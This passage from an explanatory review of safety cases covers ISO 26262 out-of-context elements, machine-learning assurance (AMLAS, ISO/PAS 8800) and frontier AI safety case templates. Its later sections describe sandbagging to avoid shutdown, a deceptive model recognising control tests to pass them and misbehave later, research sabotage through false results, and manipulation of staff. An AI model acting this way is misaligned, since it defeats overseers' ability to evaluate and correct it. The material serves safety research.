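This exactly meets the limit of ±0.04 radians, which is about 2.3 degrees, or about 12 centimetres at the end of a 3-metre arm. A sensor with an error of 0.03 radians would allow a total error of 0.05 radians and break the requirement.

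Only the last figure is the supplier's own, and it starts as a guess. In Šljivo and colleagues' method, the supplier writes preliminary contracts before developing the software, using target values where the real behaviour is still unknown. After development, the supplier replaces the targets with measured values and attaches the test results. If the command's error turned out to be 0.015 radians, the supplier could improve the software or tighten the assumption about the sensor from 0.02 to 0.015. A supplier can therefore start with some uncertainty about its own product, as long as it knows which quantity to measure and can adjust the rest of the contract to fit.

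### Why one machine's timer setting fails in the other

A leak can keep the arm from reaching its position or make it move much more slowly than usual, and the leak gets worse while the component keeps trying. The watchdog is a timer that switches the component off after a set time. If *t* is the time the arm needs to rise from its lowest to its highest position under full load, the integrator must choose a time limit *w* so that

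*t* ≤ *w* ≤ 1.2*t*

A shorter limit could stop a healthy arm before it arrives. A longer one would give a leak more time to spray oil.

Šljivo and colleagues reused the component in two loaders from the same product line. The large loader's arm takes about 10 seconds to rise, so its limit must be between 10 and 12 seconds. The small loader's arm takes about 5 seconds, so its limit must be between 5 and 6 seconds.

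The ranges do not overlap, so no single setting works in both machines. A setting of 11 seconds suits the large loader, but in the small one it would let the component run for 6 seconds after a healthy arm had finished. Reducing it to 5.5 seconds would suit the small loader but stop the large one's arm about halfway through a full lift. Two machines can share a setting only if the slower arm takes no more than 1.2 times as long as the faster one.

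The supplier avoids this problem by writing the contract as a relation between two quantities, so that each integrator calculates its own range. A fixed limit of 11 seconds would have been correct for the first customer and wrong for the second, like the programmers' reasoning about horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. But the contract still depends on an accurate raise time, and it formally assumes only that this value is greater than zero. An integrator who copied the raise time and the time limit from the large loader to the small one would satisfy every inequality in the contract, and only a measurement of the arm would reveal the mistake.

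### Which requirements dropped out

| | Large loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Closed construction sites | Often outside construction sites, for example in public service |
| Speed limit for the component | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Time limit | 10–12 seconds | 5–6 seconds |
| Accuracy contract | Not met | Met |
| Correct-values contract | Not met | Not met |
| Assumed requirements in the safety argument | Four | All six |

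The requirement to stop within ±0.04 radians did not apply to the large loader. That machine works in a controlled environment on tasks that need little precision, so a wrong flow command is not considered hazardous. Ordinary quality management covered accuracy, and the engineers did not need to ensure that the sensor and hydraulics met the accuracy contract.

The small loader does more precise work, and there is less control over who is nearby. Its designers use a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code that reveals accidental changes to the position stored in memory. These measures satisfy the accuracy contract, which is enough to support the requirement. The correct-values contract would have been too expensive to satisfy.

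The large loader's argument also leaves out the requirement to switch off when a movement takes too long. Šljivo and colleagues do not explain this omission separately. The timer should still be there, because the argument keeps the watchdog contract, a strong contract that must hold in every machine. But their analysis found that a leak could endanger the driver and bystanders in every situation they considered, so a reviewer would want to know why the requirement no longer applies on a closed site. The accuracy requirement provides an example of a satisfactory explanation.

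Šljivo and colleagues advise against reusing a finished argument because the two machines needed different ones, and an argument written before the machine is known may contain claims that are irrelevant to it. They instead keep each contract with its evidence, check which contracts hold in the new machine, and generate an argument from those. The process is only partly automatic because someone still has to match the assumed requirements to the real ones by hand and judge by inspection whether the contracts are enough to support each requirement. The author of a template works in the opposite order, starting with an argument and then looking for evidence to put in it.

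The study demonstrates a method but does not measure whether it improves safety. It does not compare the contracts with an ordinary safety manual or count the mistakes that either would have caught. The method also assumes that engineers have already written contracts for the rest of the machine. Two loaders from one product line are a fairly easy test, because a real SEooC supplier may have to serve carmakers whose plans it has never seen.

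### A parking lock for a car nobody has chosen

*Systematic Application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* (Ruiz, Melzi and Kelly, 2015) applies the procedure to a whole system, the electric parking lock of an electric car. When the driver selects "P", a motor pushes a metal pawl into the transmission so the wheels can't turn. Melzi worked at Fiat's research centre. Ruiz López describes the study in more detail in a doctoral thesis that Kelly co-supervised.

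The parking lock is an SEooC because its engineers did not develop it for a particular car, although it resembles an item in having its own sensors, controller and motor and performing a complete function. The engineers assumed a maximum speed and weight for the car, certain sensor signals, and standard connections to the dashboard and transmission. Any car can use the system once the car's engineers have checked that it meets these assumptions.

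The weight limit matters because a heavier car pulls harder against its transmission when parked on a slope. The force is *mg* sin θ, where *m* is the car's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. On a 20% slope, for example, a 1,500 kg car pulls with about 2,900 newtons and a 2,000 kg car with about 3,800 newtons. A pawl strong enough for the first car might not hold the second, so a supplier can promise that a car will stay where the driver parks it only if the car is within a weight limit.

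To make the assumptions less ambiguous, Ruiz López wrote them as sentences with typed blanks. For example, "{agent} will {action} {condition}" becomes a claim that the driver will lock the car before leaving it to charge. The support for this claim is a label inside the charging port lid that reminds the driver. The template makes clear who must do what, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Drivers ignore labels, so this assumption deserves more scrutiny than one about a voltage or a signal. The system also sounds an alarm if the driver opens the door without selecting "P", which is probably harder to ignore.

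The engineers compared the car's functional safety requirements with those they had assumed for the parking lock, and recorded the links in a contract. They had no information about how the rest of the car was developed. The study covered only two parts of ISO 26262, on the early safety concept and system-level development. Like the wheel loader study, it shows that engineers can follow the procedure, but it doesn't measure whether the car became safer.

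### Complaints about the guidance, and the third edition

Soon after the SEooC procedure appeared, Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, considered it difficult to apply in an ordinary supply chain, where a chip maker sells to a parts supplier that sells to a carmaker. Each company works from assumptions about the next one, and because these assumptions are ambiguous, it is hard to decide who is responsible for what. Their example was electric-motor driver software, which might be used in a power steering system or in something much less critical.

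Ruiz and colleagues wrote that ISO 26262 lacked a systematic process for putting the concept into practice. Šljivo and colleagues similarly wrote that engineers learn they should assume certain information and validate it later, but get no detailed guidance on how to do either. All three groups were proposing their own methods, which gave them a reason to emphasise the gap. But the gap was probably real, because ZVEI was still writing basic advice for integrators in 2020.

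The second edition, from 2018, did little to fill that gap. Its SEooC guidance, in Part 10, takes up about eight pages, compared with about nine in the first edition, and includes worked examples of a system, a hardware component and a software component. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) lists trucks, buses, motorcycles and semiconductors among the main changes since the first edition, but not SEooCs. Part 10 is also only informative, and if it conflicts with another part of ISO 26262, the other part applies.

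ISO is working on a third edition. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 21 October 2024 as the start of work on Part 3. That part's title will probably change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a 12-week vote on the draft of Part 10 (ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*) and a vote on the draft of Part 8 (ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*). The Part 8 draft keeps both software qualification and the proven-in-use argument, and also covers the integration of safety-related systems not developed under ISO 26262.

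The votes should close in early January 2027. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety company UL, predicted that the third edition would not appear until 2027, which still looks realistic. The 2018 edition remains current until the third is published.

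## Learned components and incomplete specifications, from 2017

The developers of the wheel loader component could state what it should do before writing any code, such as stopping the arm within 0.04 radians of a recorded position. Nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian, so developers train a neural network on labelled pictures and then test how well it learned.

### The missing specification

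*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) identifies which parts of the car safety standard conflict with the use of learned components. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 check each step from safety goal to code against the one before, which assumes a complete specification of the component. A training set is a poor substitute because it contains only some of the situations the car will meet.

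Salay and colleagues doubted that better specifications would fill this gap, because people seem to recognise pedestrians partly from examples, so a full set of rules may be impossible. Partial rules still help. Software can, for instance, reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. They recommended that ISO relax the demand for a complete specification for such functions, and require both a specification of the training data and protection against the network's mistakes. One such protection is a second recogniser trained on different data. If its output differs from the first's, one of them may be wrong.

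They also recommended allowing machine learning only inside individual components, with conventional software connecting them. Other researchers had trained one network to steer a car directly from camera images. Such a system has no separate lane detector or route planner for an assessor to examine. Even if someone identified parts of the network that did those jobs, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them. This also makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

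About 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to a trained network at all. One of these is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, separated two causes of the problem, and weighted each method by how strongly ISO recommends it:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
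|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

These scores count methods and do not measure how many faults each method would catch. But they suggest that even a partial specification is useful, since engineers can test a network against it without understanding how the network works.

### A pedestrian detector in six stages

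*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case around such a partial specification. The method has six stages, each with its own argument pattern.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a network uses a camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. The developers assumed a rural road with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, a top speed of 70 km/h and clear daytime weather. They chose these easy conditions so they could complete a whole safety case.

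| Stage and main claim | Settled before training | Filled in afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope: the component meets the safety requirements assigned to it | The car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent; the operating conditions | Changes that later stages make necessary |
| 2. Requirements: the network's requirements correctly express the safety requirements | 93% accuracy within 80 metres; at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres; at most one false alarm per 1,000 images | Evidence from stage 5 that the network meets them |
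| 3. Data: the images are sufficient | Pedestrians at every angle, from 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h; correct labels | Extra images if tests reveal a weakness |
| 4. Learning: the developers trained and chose the network properly | The type of network | The trained network, its internal test results and a log of decisions |
| 5. Verification: the network meets each requirement on new data | Separate test images and the pass marks | The test results |
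| 6. Deployment: the component remains safe in the whole system | Scenarios for testing the system | Results of those tests; known errors and the system's response to them |

The developers could set some of the numbers only after training, including the minimum confidence at which the network reports a pedestrian. They set this threshold at 0.448, using 27,843 validation images to keep false alarms within the limit.

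The simulator produced images of eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios. The developers trained the network on three of the figures, all adults, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final verification. Testers settle the claim about accuracy by running the finished network on these unfamiliar figures and comparing its score with the 93% threshold. Borg and colleagues report validating this threshold during system testing and consider the evidence for the learned component sufficient. They also stress that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

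The 93% figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. A test can show that a network reaches it, but someone has to justify separately that it is high enough. The developers judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do almost nothing if the car braked for no reason. A car without an attentive driver would need a different judgement about missed pedestrians, and probably a different threshold.

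Even 93% in single images may not be enough to meet the system's other requirements. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If it misses 7% of images at random, the probability of two or more misses in a sequence is

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042

About 4% of sequences would therefore fail, but the requirement allows only 1%. To meet it, the network could miss no more than about 3.3% of images. Consecutive images look alike, so real misses probably cluster, and the true failure rate could be higher.

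If a network fails its tests, AMLAS lets the team collect more data, retrain the network or reconsider the requirements. Reconsidering makes sense if a requirement was needlessly strict, but it also allows a team to lower the requirement to whatever the network achieved. A reviewer can check for this because the team must justify the network's requirements against the safety requirements of the wider system.

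AMLAS comes closer than the SEooC procedure to an argument about an unknown component, since its users can prepare all six patterns before the network exists. They can do this because they know what the network is for. The braking system's developers traced its dangerous errors to two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, and could write a test for each. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with components of this kind and not with large language models, whose uses are much harder to list.

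### When daylight is an assumption

If a carmaker uses the pedestrian detector at dusk, the network is working outside the conditions it was trained and tested in, even though no part has broken. The Ariane 4 software was likewise used outside its tested conditions on Ariane 5. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of an object classifier developed for good light, and recommend monitoring whether such assumptions still hold throughout the system's life. A car could measure the light level and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

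Light is easy to measure, but a network may also be sensitive to conditions that nobody thought to list, or to combinations of conditions. Another AMLAS example has 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Engineers can search the data for missing combinations, but only among the conditions they have listed.

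The braking system has a second network meant to detect images unlike the training data. It compresses and reconstructs each image, then rejects the image if the reconstruction differs too much from it. Its results were highly unreliable for nearby objects, so the developers use it only for objects at least 10 metres away, a distance a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a second. The supplier of such a component would have to declare this limit as an assumption of use, but could discover it only by testing the trained network.

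The evidence about unfamiliar objects is also weak. The simulated examples of non-pedestrians were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and rejecting these shapes does little to show that the system would handle a deer correctly. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data limits the validity of such examples.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the requirements

In December 2024, ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts two existing standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, for AI in road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities are inadequate, as when a detector fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. The vehicle's engineers still analyse hazards and assign safety requirements to the AI system, whose developers turn these into requirements for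 the network and its data. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that conventional software inside the AI system, such as a program that prepares images, stays under ISO 26262.

BSI, the British standards body, published an example using stop signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, begins with the vehicle and works down to the training images:

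| Who sets the requirement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle engineers | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Vehicle engineers | The AI system detects a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres, and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| AI developers | The network's mean average precision is at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness |
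| AI developers | The images represent those from the vehicle's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads |

Mean average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position in one score. A network could therefore miss signs and still score well if it does well on the rest, so the developers must justify why a score of 0.90 is high enough to satisfy each of the vehicle's requirements.

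ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the AI developers to report back to the vehicle engineers if the network meets its requirements only under some conditions. In the BSI example, the chosen network kept its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins suggests that the vehicle engineers might respond to such a finding by allowing the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

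However, the haze result doesn't fully support the claim that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins gives no human score and doesn't translate 0.5 into how far a driver could see. According to the AMLAS guidance, a measured tolerance to altered images is of little use until someone relates it to real conditions.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the broader objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. According to the paper, they have not done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car under certain conditions but can require the driver to take over. Without such targets, the AI developers have no justified figure to replace 0.90.

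### Learned elements without a vehicle

No clause or annex heading in ISO/PAS 8800 refers to elements developed out of context, and its introduction describes a "project-specific assurance argument". But the document adapts ISO 26262 rather than replacing it, so a supplier could probably still use the SEooC procedure for a trained detector. The supplier's assumptions would have to cover the roads, weather and camera.

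A broken assumption may be harder to fix in a learned component than in a conventional one. If a carmaker mounts an accelerometer on a flexible panel, a bracket may solve the problem. If it mounts the pedestrian detector's camera much higher than the camera that took the training images, the supplier may have to collect new images, retrain the network and then repeat the tests.

Hawkins and colleagues list UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, among the guidance to use alongside AMLAS. AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and could use the revision to add guidance for suppliers who don't yet have a vehicle.

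### Moving a trained network to a new setting

In the BSI example, the developers reused images from German roads, although the vehicle was for Britain, and started with a trained network from an autonomous truck.

| What changed | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| The camera | Compared the two cameras' performance and confirmed that the images had the same resolution |
| The country | Removed images of signs that Britain does not use |
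| The weather | Added artificial images because the data had too few with heavy rain |
| The vehicle | Trained the truck's network further and tested the result against the new requirements |

Removing German signs does not add British signs that are missing from German roads, and Hawkins does not mention that Britain drives on the left, which changes where many signs appear in the picture. These gaps may matter little for stop signs, which look much alike in the two countries, but they would matter for a detector that had to read every sign.

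Hawkins considers the truck's driving scenes similar enough for its network to be a good starting point, and reusing the network saved training effort. The safety argument doesn't have to rely on Hawkins's judgement, because the new network must still pass its own tests and a separate team prepares the final test images.

AMLAS requires developers to justify their use of existing data separately. Hawkins and colleagues discuss JAAD, a public dataset that shows pedestrians in many poses but at a limited range of crossings. Developers who use it must explain why those crossings are relevant to the roads where the system is meant to operate, and may have to check the labels again. AMLAS also requires developers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they put an updated component into the system.

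To move the pedestrian detector from a country road by day to a city at night, its developers could keep the argument patterns and much of the test procedure. They would need a new hazard analysis, new operating conditions, images of crowds and headlights, and probably a retrained network. They would also have to justify the 93% threshold again and replace the test results that supported the original claim.

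## Safety case templates for frontier AI, from 2024

A frontier AI model, unlike a pedestrian detector, can be used for many different tasks. One user may ask for a wedding speech and another for help finding flaws in a power company's software. Researchers preparing safety arguments for these models therefore tend to start from a harm, such as an attack on the power grid, and work out which abilities a model would need to contribute to it.

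### Inability and what comes after it

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the possible arguments into four families. For an attack on the power grid, they would look like this:

| Family | What the developer argues |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not carry out or assist the attack, even if nobody restricted it |
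| Control | Monitoring and other restrictions around the model would prevent the attack |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do it, but reliably behaves as its developers intend |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also expected the first safety cases to rely on inability arguments and later ones to need other kinds of argument. They pointed out that these other kinds had no well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on these arguments just as the models became more dangerous.

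An inability argument, in the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give it, makes six claims:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has found ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a model that fails them could not cause the harm in those ways.
3. The model fails the tasks even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) to do them.
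4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real users and the model are.

A developer can start work on the attacks and the proxy tasks before training the model, but can't see whether the model fails until training is finished. Clymer and colleagues expect the last claim to be hard to justify. Users combine models with "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task. The developer might argue that future improvements in scaffolding will be small, or promise to reassess the model as they appear.

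### The cyber inability template

In November 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) turned this outline into a template for cyber risk. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, and its top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It omits the similar branches that a full safety case would need for biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers.

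| Level | Fixed in advance | Left for the developer to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No unacceptable cyber risk | The model, the form of release and the level of risk that is acceptable |
| Kinds of attack | Tests deal with conventional attacks, and monitoring deals with novel ones | The monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for withdrawing the model |
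| Risk models | Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, and the list includes the easiest attacks | The list and the reasons for choosing it |
| Proxy tasks | Test scores stand for the abilities of different kinds of attacker | The tasks and the threshold scores |
| Evaluation settings | Testers try the model in the ways an attacker might use it | Automated tests, automated tests with human help, or experiments with human users |
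| Evidence | Results, with reasons to believe that the testers got the best out of the model | Scores, transcripts and independent reviews |

In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The attacker tries to find and exploit flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't "uplift" this person to or above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They are easy to mark because the player either finds the text or doesn't.

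Goemans and colleagues give no threshold scores, so suppose that non-experts with only a search engine solve 20% of the exercises and apprentices solve 45%, which becomes the threshold. If non-experts who use the model solve 30%, the developer can claim that the model doesn't raise them to apprentice level on these exercises. The developer needs a similar result for each set of exercises, evaluation setting and risk model.

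In this example, the model made the non-experts 50% better, but the template counts only a move to a higher skill level as uplift. It also misses cases where a model makes attackers faster but no more skilled. For example, an apprentice might become able to attack a hundred companies in the time it used to take to attack one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later versions should cover the scale and frequency of attacks.

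### From a low score to a missing ability

The testers have observed only a score of 30%. Inferring the top claim from that score takes several more steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Step in the argument | What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The score is low, so the model lacks the skills the exercises measure | Testers brought out the model's full ability | An attacker has better tools or training data, or the model did badly on purpose |
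| It lacks these skills, so it can't help with a real attack of this kind | The exercises resemble real attacks, and the thresholds match real attackers | Volunteers in the study tried less hard than criminals would |
| It can't help with the easiest attacks, so it can't help with harder ones | What is hard for people is also hard for the model | The model is unusually good at something that people find difficult |
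| It can't help with the listed attacks, so it poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attack | The list includes every attack that matters | Governments keep some methods secret |
| Conventional attacks are no concern, so neither is cyber risk as a whole | Monitoring catches novel attacks in time | The damage is done before anyone can respond, or people have already copied an openly released model |

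Goemans and colleagues focus mostly on the first step. They want developers to test against sophisticated attackers by trying different prompts, giving the model tools, fine-tuning it on successful examples and continuing until further effort brings little improvement. They also recommend cautious thresholds. With a threshold of 35% in the example above, a model that barely passed could improve by 10 percentage points before it brought non-experts up to apprentice level. If better scaffolding later added 20 points, this margin would be too small.

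A model might also sandbag, which means doing badly on a test on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could do this. Fine-tuning a model on successful examples makes sandbagging harder, but it can still fail to reveal an ability if the examples are poor or if the model would succeed by a method the testers didn't think of.

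They leave three claims in the template as assumptions without evidence:

- Conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks.
- The choice of tasks and the threshold scores are the only features of the proxy tests that need checking.
- Weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons why testers might underestimate a model.

The first is true by definition. The other two could be as incomplete as the insulin pump's hazard log. The claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks does have evidence, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

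The template treats every claim as either true or false. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in each of the five steps in the table. If the steps are independent, the developer should be about 77% confident in the whole chain (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Goemans and colleagues suggest adding such probabilities in future work.

AISI considers its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* a good argument for models with low enough abilities, but says confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds, because small errors in the tests or thresholds then matter more. Above a threshold, the developer needs another kind of argument. The template covers only inability, whereas a capability-conditional template, whose claims depend on which abilities the finished model has, could include a branch for each kind of argument.

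### Sketches for models that did not yet exist

In August 2024, AISI announced that it would also sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a sketch as a best guess at how to argue that one particular system is safe, unlike a template. The system can be imaginary, in which case whoever writes the sketch chooses its abilities.

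In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a model slightly better than humans at AI research, working inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another does experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, doing one or two weeks of human work, then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre.

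Humans may not be able to tell whether such a model's answers are right, so the company trains it through debate. In the sketch's version, one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Humans judge only small parts of the dispute, and the systems receive rewards based on the outcome. If the rules work, the best strategy for both systems is to be honest.

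| Claim in the sketch | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both systems close to their best strategies | Neither system avoids a good strategy to stop training from reinforcing it |
| At that point, the model is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | No system can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough |
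| In use, the error rate stays below ε | The company continues the training after deployment |
| An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome | A few bad decisions can do only limited damage |

The last claim is stronger than it may look. If ε is 1% and the model answers 10,000 questions, up to 100 answers may be wrong, and they could be the 100 that matter most. The sketch therefore relies on a result about "low-stakes" settings. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost and *k* the delay before the company retrains the model. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a model that has the right goals, grows no faster than

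ρ*k*√*T*

The average loss per decision is then at most proportional to ρ*k*/√*T*, so this bound is ten times smaller after 10,000 decisions than after 100. The bound is useful to a company that can tolerate some bad research reports, but not if one decision could cause a catastrophe.

Unlike the wheel loader contracts, the sketch includes assumptions about the component itself, for example that the model is not *extremely* superhuman. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet make a strong argument from the sketch, partly because there was no known way to rule out that a model was avoiding good strategies during training.

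Anthropic's Roger Grosse had written three shorter safety case sketches in 2024 for models at "ASL-4", a level in the company's safety policy for models that might, for example, do AI research by themselves or help someone cause a catastrophe. A forum post, *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, quotes Grosse's opinion that none of them fully deals with the risk of sabotage. An unofficial summary, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, describes how each would work.

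In the interpretability sketch, researchers look inside the model for patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to deception or harmful plans. They have to assume that they can identify these features and that harmless work doesn't activate them. The stopping rule is unusually clear. If such features become active more than a handful of times in deployment, Anthropic withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Goldowsky-Dill argues in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* that this is difficult because the features must almost never be active in harmless use, but the automatic method for interpreting a feature needs examples of it being active.

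The control sketch assumes that the model may be deceptive and looking for an opportunity to do harm. Weaker, trusted models check its output, and researchers set up fake opportunities to misbehave. Suppose the model would misbehave in 1% of real opportunities and can't tell fake ones from real ones. Its chance of passing 500 independent tests is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it can recognise the tests, it can pass all 500 and still misbehave later. According to the summary, how to show that tests are indistinguishable from real use is an open problem.

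In the incentives sketch, researchers investigate whether training rewards deception. The model writes its reasoning on a scratchpad that the reward system can't see, and the researchers compare the rewards for deceptive and honest reasoning. They have to assume that the scratchpad shows the reasoning that matters, that the model wasn't already deceptive before this stage of training, and that its behaviour in training carries over to real use.

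Control arguments also work only up to a certain level of model capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers a model that tries to manipulate the company's staff. The red team's attacks must be at least as good as any the model could think of, which is hard to justify once the model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that work on a deployed model revealed practical constraints that sketches of imaginary systems had missed.

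### A wider set of parts

The cyber template covers only one danger, and each sketch covers only one imaginary system. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted safety case parts that developers could combine for any AI system. The team, mostly from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies. Many claimed that a system was "no worse than" another without saying how safe the other was, and no more than about 10% connected their safety claims to monitoring after release.

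Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, or at least as safe as some other system. A constrained claim applies only within limits, for example when authorised employees use the system with text from internal sources. A capability-limited claim is that the system is safe because it lacks some capability.

They count a model's trained refusals as one kind of capability limit. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even after fine-tuning, and they treat a refusal as closer to evidence of trustworthiness. The difference matters to a reviewer because an attacker might remove the refusal by fine-tuning and find the ability still there.

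The six types of argument overlap, and one safety case may use several:

| Argument | How it supports a claim |
|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each meet their requirements |
| Comparative | The system does no worse than a known alternative |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a recognised risk framework |
| Causal | Engineers found the cause of a failure and removed it |
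| Capability-oriented | Restrictions or the model's own limits prevent the harm |
| Normative | The system follows accepted standards |

The seven kinds of evidence are tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, numerical risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records from real use, and analysis of the model's internal workings. Lee and colleagues describe what makes each kind good. For example, tests should represent real use, and records should be recent and identify the version of the system.

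They combine these parts into four patterns:

| Pattern | Problem | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Developers find new abilities and dangers only by testing | Controls work, known failures have explanations and fixes, and the remaining failure rate is below a limit |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody knows the right answers | The system is no worse than an accepted alternative, within a stated margin |
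| Continuous evolution | The model or its tools keep changing | Each update is about as safe as the last version, and safety measurements stay within set limits |
| Threshold-based decisions | Several limits apply and may conflict | The system meets the relevant limits, and the developer can justify how to combine or rank them |

Discovery-driven evaluation comes closest to an argument about an unknown model, because it includes a process for adding dangers as testers find them. A limit on the failure rate also determines how many tests they need. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 independent tests with no failures. The result applies only to the kinds of use the tests represent, so it provides little evidence about an ability nobody has thought to test.

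The continuous-evolution pattern's example claim is that an update causes no "statistically significant degradation", but a test can miss real degradation because it is too small. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. In 200 tests of each version, the developer would expect about two failures before the update and four after it, which is far too small a difference to be significant. The developer could then declare the update safe. The marginal-risk pattern avoids this by requiring confidence that any increase in risk is within a stated margin.

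### The tender evaluation study

Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and then resolve their differences. The pilot replaced one reviewer with GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules. The designers chose not to train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers.

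No bid has a known correct score, so the claim is only that a human and an AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two humans. The researchers compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Two humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases on average, compared with 2.8% for a human and the AI. If these are percentages of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender.

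They also wanted to show with 95% confidence that the added risk, Δ, was below 5%. However, they give Δ as −0.2% in one place (the difference between the two rates) and as 2.8% in another (the rate for the human and the AI). The new arrangement could therefore pass while being inconsistent in up to 8% of cases under the first definition, or up to 5% under the second. Both figures are well above the 3% for two humans, so passing this test doesn't establish that the new arrangement is at least as reliable.

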